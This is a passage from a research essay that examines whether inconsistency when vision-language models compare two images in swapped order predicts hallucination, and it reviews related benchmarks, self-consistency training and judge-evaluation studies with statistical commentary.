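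The sample size needed depends on how large a difference the tester wants to be able to detect. If 30% of asymmetric pairs and 10% of symmetric pairs contained a hallucination, about 60 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the same test would need nearly 700 pairs of each kind.

### Four combinations

Each coded pair falls into one of four cells. The examples in the top row are invented, and those in the bottom row come from PairBench.

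| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | A model gives a market stall and its blurred copy 10 in both orders and describes them correctly. | A model gives the same pair 10 in both orders, but both reasons mention a dog that is not there. |
| **Asymmetric** | Qwen2-VL-7B gives a photograph and its blurred copy 6, then 9, and invents nothing. | Gemini-1.5-Pro gives a sandwich and its recoloured copy 10, then 1, and mistakes the copy for a mould. |

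The model invents a dog in both pictures, so the dog doesn't affect the score and a swap test cannot reveal it. The bottom-left cell shows the opposite limit, where a gap between the scores for the two orders can prove that a score is wrong but not that the reason given for it is wrong.

The hallucination rate among symmetric pairs matters as much as the rate among asymmetric ones. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs are asymmetric, and that hallucinations occur in 30% of those and in 10% of the rest. There are then 45 hallucinations among the asymmetric pairs and 85 among the symmetric ones. Although the rate is three times as high among the asymmetric pairs, someone who checked only those would find about a third of the hallucinations, and 105 of the 150 pairs checked would contain none.

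Difficulty alone could also produce such a difference. Suppose that 35% of hard pairs and 5% of easy ones contain a hallucination, regardless of symmetry. If 160 of 200 asymmetric pairs are hard, 58 of the 200 will contain a hallucination. If only 40 of 200 symmetric pairs are hard, 22 of the 200 will. The rates are 29% and 11%, and the difference comes entirely from difficulty. The sampling in step 1 therefore has to balance the types of pair and strengths of edit.

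### Making a model more consistent

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by reducing a model's sensitivity to order and checking whether it then hallucinates less. Gupta and Gandelsman tried this on a small scale with their test-time training method, which makes a model's question-first answers more like its image-first ones. They had InternVL2-8B write one-sentence captions for 500 COCO photographs and scored the captions with CHAIR, which counts objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image.

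| Condition | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Image first, no training | 6.8% (34 captions) | 3.9% |
| Question first, no training | 7.2% (36 captions) | 4.1% |
| Question first, after training | 6.2% (31 captions) | 3.4% |

The fall from 36 captions to 31 is in the direction expected if asymmetry and hallucination are linked, but it is too small to establish a link. If the two sets of captions are treated as independent, the reduction is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2. A paired test would be more sensitive because the captions describe the same photographs. But even in the most favourable case, where training corrected five captions and spoiled none, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

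The untrained model's results are arguably more informative. On MMStar, putting the question first lowered InternVL2-8B's accuracy by 26 points. In captioning, the same change added only two captions with invented objects. A model can therefore be very sensitive to order on one task while order hardly affects its rate of invented objects on another. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a caption request gives the model much less information about what to look for than a multiple-choice question does.

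After training, the question-first captions also contained slightly fewer invented objects than the untrained image-first captions, which had supplied the initial target. This could be chance, or the training may have done more than align the two orders. A model can also improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so a larger trial should report how many real objects the captions cover. Without pairing, that trial would need roughly 10,000 captions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.2% to 6.2%.

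The experiment moved an image relative to a question instead of swapping two images, so even a clear result would not show whether more symmetric comparisons of pictures go with fewer hallucinations.

### Agreement between long and short answers

There is better evidence that another kind of inconsistency signals hallucination. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model describe an image at length, then asked it yes-or-no questions based on the claims in its description. A model that had described a potted plant might answer "No" when asked whether the image contained one.

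The researchers checked 100 short questions per model by hand. These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model:

| Type of claim | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists | 94% | 97% |
| An object has an attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Objects stand in a relation | 77% | 74% |

A "No" contradicts the description, and for claims that an object exists, a contradiction was nearly always a sign of hallucination. It was a weaker sign for claims about attributes and relations. The 100 questions are spread over six cells, with about 17 answers per cell on average, so the differences between the last two rows mean little.

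The "Yes" column corresponds to the top-right cell of the four combinations. When the short answer confirmed a claim about a relation, it was wrong 26% of the time. In those cases the model had made the same mistake twice, so checking whether the short answer agreed with the claim could not reveal it.

Han and colleagues then trained models to prefer whichever of their own responses drew fewer "No" answers. They tested the trained models on AMBER, which measures hallucination in captions and in answers to short questions about objects, attributes and relations.

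| Model | AMBER captions with a hallucination, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 36.4% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.5% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA-LLaMA3-8B | 30.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6% | 25.2% |

The improvement was large for LLaVA-v1.5-7B but very small for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the four. Counting "No" answers also favours responses that make fewer claims, but that was probably not the main reason LLaVA-v1.5-7B improved, because the share of real objects its captions covered fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. Although LLaVA-v1.5-7B invented fewer objects, its accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations fell from 73.9% to 64.5%.

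None of these percentages applies to swaps. When a description contradicts a short answer, the two disagree about one identifiable claim, and the short answer is usually more reliable. When swapping the items changes a similarity score from 8 to 3, the numbers don't identify a disputed claim, and neither order is known to be more reliable.

The method could still help explain an asymmetric verdict. A tester could split both reasons into claims and ask the model about each picture separately. If Gemini answered "No" to "Does this picture show a dental mould?", that would suggest it had misperceived the picture in only one order. If every claim in GPT-4o's two answers passed this check, a shift of scale would be more likely. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on swapped pairs.

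### Errors that arise from comparing images

*MIHBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucination when a model receives several images. Its 4,000 questions include whether two images contain the same number of a given object, and whether four images show the same object. The order of the images should not affect either answer.

Comparing images can introduce new errors. In one example, a model was asked about two street scenes separately. It correctly reported no traffic lights in the first but wrongly reported two in the second. When asked to compare the scenes, it repeated that error and also wrongly reported a traffic light in the first. A model that makes no errors on single images may therefore still make them when comparing images.

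To see how strongly errors in the two settings are correlated, the researchers split counting questions into separate questions about each image. For the open model Mantis, errors on single images had a correlation of 0.62 with errors about the companion image in the joint answer. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers defined the second kind of error only for cases that already contained the first, which nearly rules out one of the four possible combinations of the two errors being present or absent.

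*MIHBench* also found that image order affected accuracy. In one test, three images showed an object from different angles and a fourth showed something else. Mantis was more likely to miss the odd one out when it came later. This is the closest *MIHBench* comes to a swap test, and it shows that moving an image can change how often a model makes an error that the paper classes as hallucination. But the test compares accuracy between positions, not the answers to the same set of images in two orders, and it involves four images and a single model.

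In the counting task, giving nearly the same answer every time would again make a model look symmetric. Half the pairs contained equal numbers of the object, yet the four models answered "yes" to only 6% to 11% of the questions. They were right 52% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing. InternVL2.5 had the lowest share of "yes" answers, at 6%. If that share was the same in each order, at most 12% of its answers could change after a swap, so it would be at least 88% symmetric while getting 47% of the questions wrong.

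Li and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors by evening out a model's attention across images. In one case, the model had missed a surfboard in the first image, which received less attention than the second throughout the network. Their adjustment raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.7 points on whether an object appears in every image (about 40 of 2,400 questions), 1.1 on counts (about 9 of 800) and 2.0 on identity (about 16 of 800). Tian and colleagues' SoFA, which also changes the attention between images, reduced the effect of order much more clearly. A study that applied either method and measured both symmetry and hallucination would test the link more directly than these separate results do.

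A suitable set of more than 10,500 image pairs already exists. Ross and colleagues used it to ask models which objects appear in both images. The best model answered only 35% of the questions exactly right, although the models did well on single images. On a harder set, 53% of the models' answers included at least one object that the images did not share. Some of those objects may have been present in one image, so this can be the same error that InternVL2.5-8B made with the parrots. Swapping the images would show whether a model names the same false object in both orders.

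### Judges that overlook invented details

A judge can also fail to penalise a hallucination in the output it is judging. *Seeing Isn't Believing* inserted errors into good answers and images, such as a statue in the description of a park that contained only trees. It tested four judges on more than 4,000 such cases: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors.

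Every pairwise comparison ran in both orders to guard against position bias, and a judge failed unless it chose only the correct version. The failure rate does not measure asymmetry, because a judge that calls the two park descriptions a tie in both orders is symmetric but fails both times.

The judges sometimes named an error in their justification but didn't lower the score. This is almost the reverse of Gemini-1.5-Pro's mould, because the judge perceived the picture correctly but its score didn't reflect that. A judge that gives the altered description full marks has overlooked the hallucinated statue, but it has hallucinated one itself only if it states that the statue is there.

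Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judges often prefer the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. Unlike a preference for one position, this bias could lead a judge to choose the same wrong answer in both orders, because the extra detail moves with the answer.

### A rival predictor

If the aim is to predict which models hallucinate, symmetry also has competition. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measure how far a model relies on the surroundings of an object instead of the object itself. They erase the object from a photograph, leave its usual companions in place and ask whether it is there. For example, they might remove a mouse from a desk that still has a keyboard and a monitor. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as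 a giraffe. A model's reliance is

R = P(wrong about the erased object) − P(wrong about the unrelated object).

The subtraction matters because some models say "yes" to almost anything, so they would do badly on the erased object even without relying on the surroundings. For a separate test with misleading stickers, the researchers used a similar method to measure reliance on words pasted onto an image. The table gives Spearman correlations with each model's error rate, or with the rise in errors caused by the stickers. "Answer bias" is the model's tendency to say "yes" about unrelated absent objects.

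| What the score predicts | Models | Reliance | Answer bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects in COCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Hallucinated objects in DASH-B, a set of misleading web images | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Errors caused by stickers that name an absent object | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

On DASH-B, a model's tendency to say "yes" predicted hallucination better than reliance did. After controlling for that tendency, the correlation between reliance and hallucination fell to 0.47 across the 30 models and to about zero among nine that were not used to design the measure. The COCO result looks stronger, but it comes only from the 18 models used in the design.

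These correlations are mostly higher than the 0.43 for symmetry, but they don't show that reliance is the better predictor. The models and benchmarks differ, and Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.59, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 0.43. A fair comparison would require running a swap test on the same 30 models and checking whether adding symmetry to reliance and answer bias improves the prediction.

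Accounting for answer bias is especially important because a model that always says "yes" looks symmetric on same-or-different questions but hallucinates every absent object it is asked about. If enough of the models tested behaved this way, symmetry would be associated with more hallucination instead of less.

Mohammad and Younis also found that models can rank differently depending on the type of question. Across 18 models, the ranking by error on questions about random objects correlated at −0.15 with the ranking by hallucination on objects the scene suggests. So a link between symmetry and performance on HallusionBench might not hold for another hallucination benchmark.

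Methods for predicting which individual claims are hallucinated should also be compared with a simple baseline. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven detection methods with a baseline based on a word's position in the caption, since hallucinated objects tend to appear later. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random hallucinated object above a random real one, where guessing scores 50%. Word position averaged 79.7% across six models, and the best method, which examines the model's attention to the image, averaged 81.3%. A swap test proposed as a detector should likewise have to beat a simple baseline, such as the length of the reason or the strength of the edit.

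### The missing direct test

Searches in December 2026 found no study that swapped two images and also measured the same models' hallucination on POPE, AMBER or CHAIR. All three use single images, so researchers would have to add a test with swapped pairs themselves. POPE, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image.

The closest studies use similar terms for different tests. *HalluPrism (2026)* swaps spatial relations in a caption, such as "left" and "right", which should change the correct answer. It omits this test on POPE, whose questions contain no such relations. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less? (2026)* reports "pair consistency", the share of cases in which a model's answer stays the same after a change to the image. A model that fails to detect the change can score well.

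CHAIR could automatically check the models' reasons on PairBench's COCO pairs, because COCO lists the objects in each photograph, but it would probably miss both of the clear hallucinations among the six printed cases. One involves a dental mould, which is not among the 80 types of COCO object that CHAIR looks for. The other involves parrots, which count as birds and so are on the list, but one of the two pictures given to InternVL2.5-8B did contain them. An automatic check would therefore have to recognise more types of object and test each claim against the particular picture it describes.
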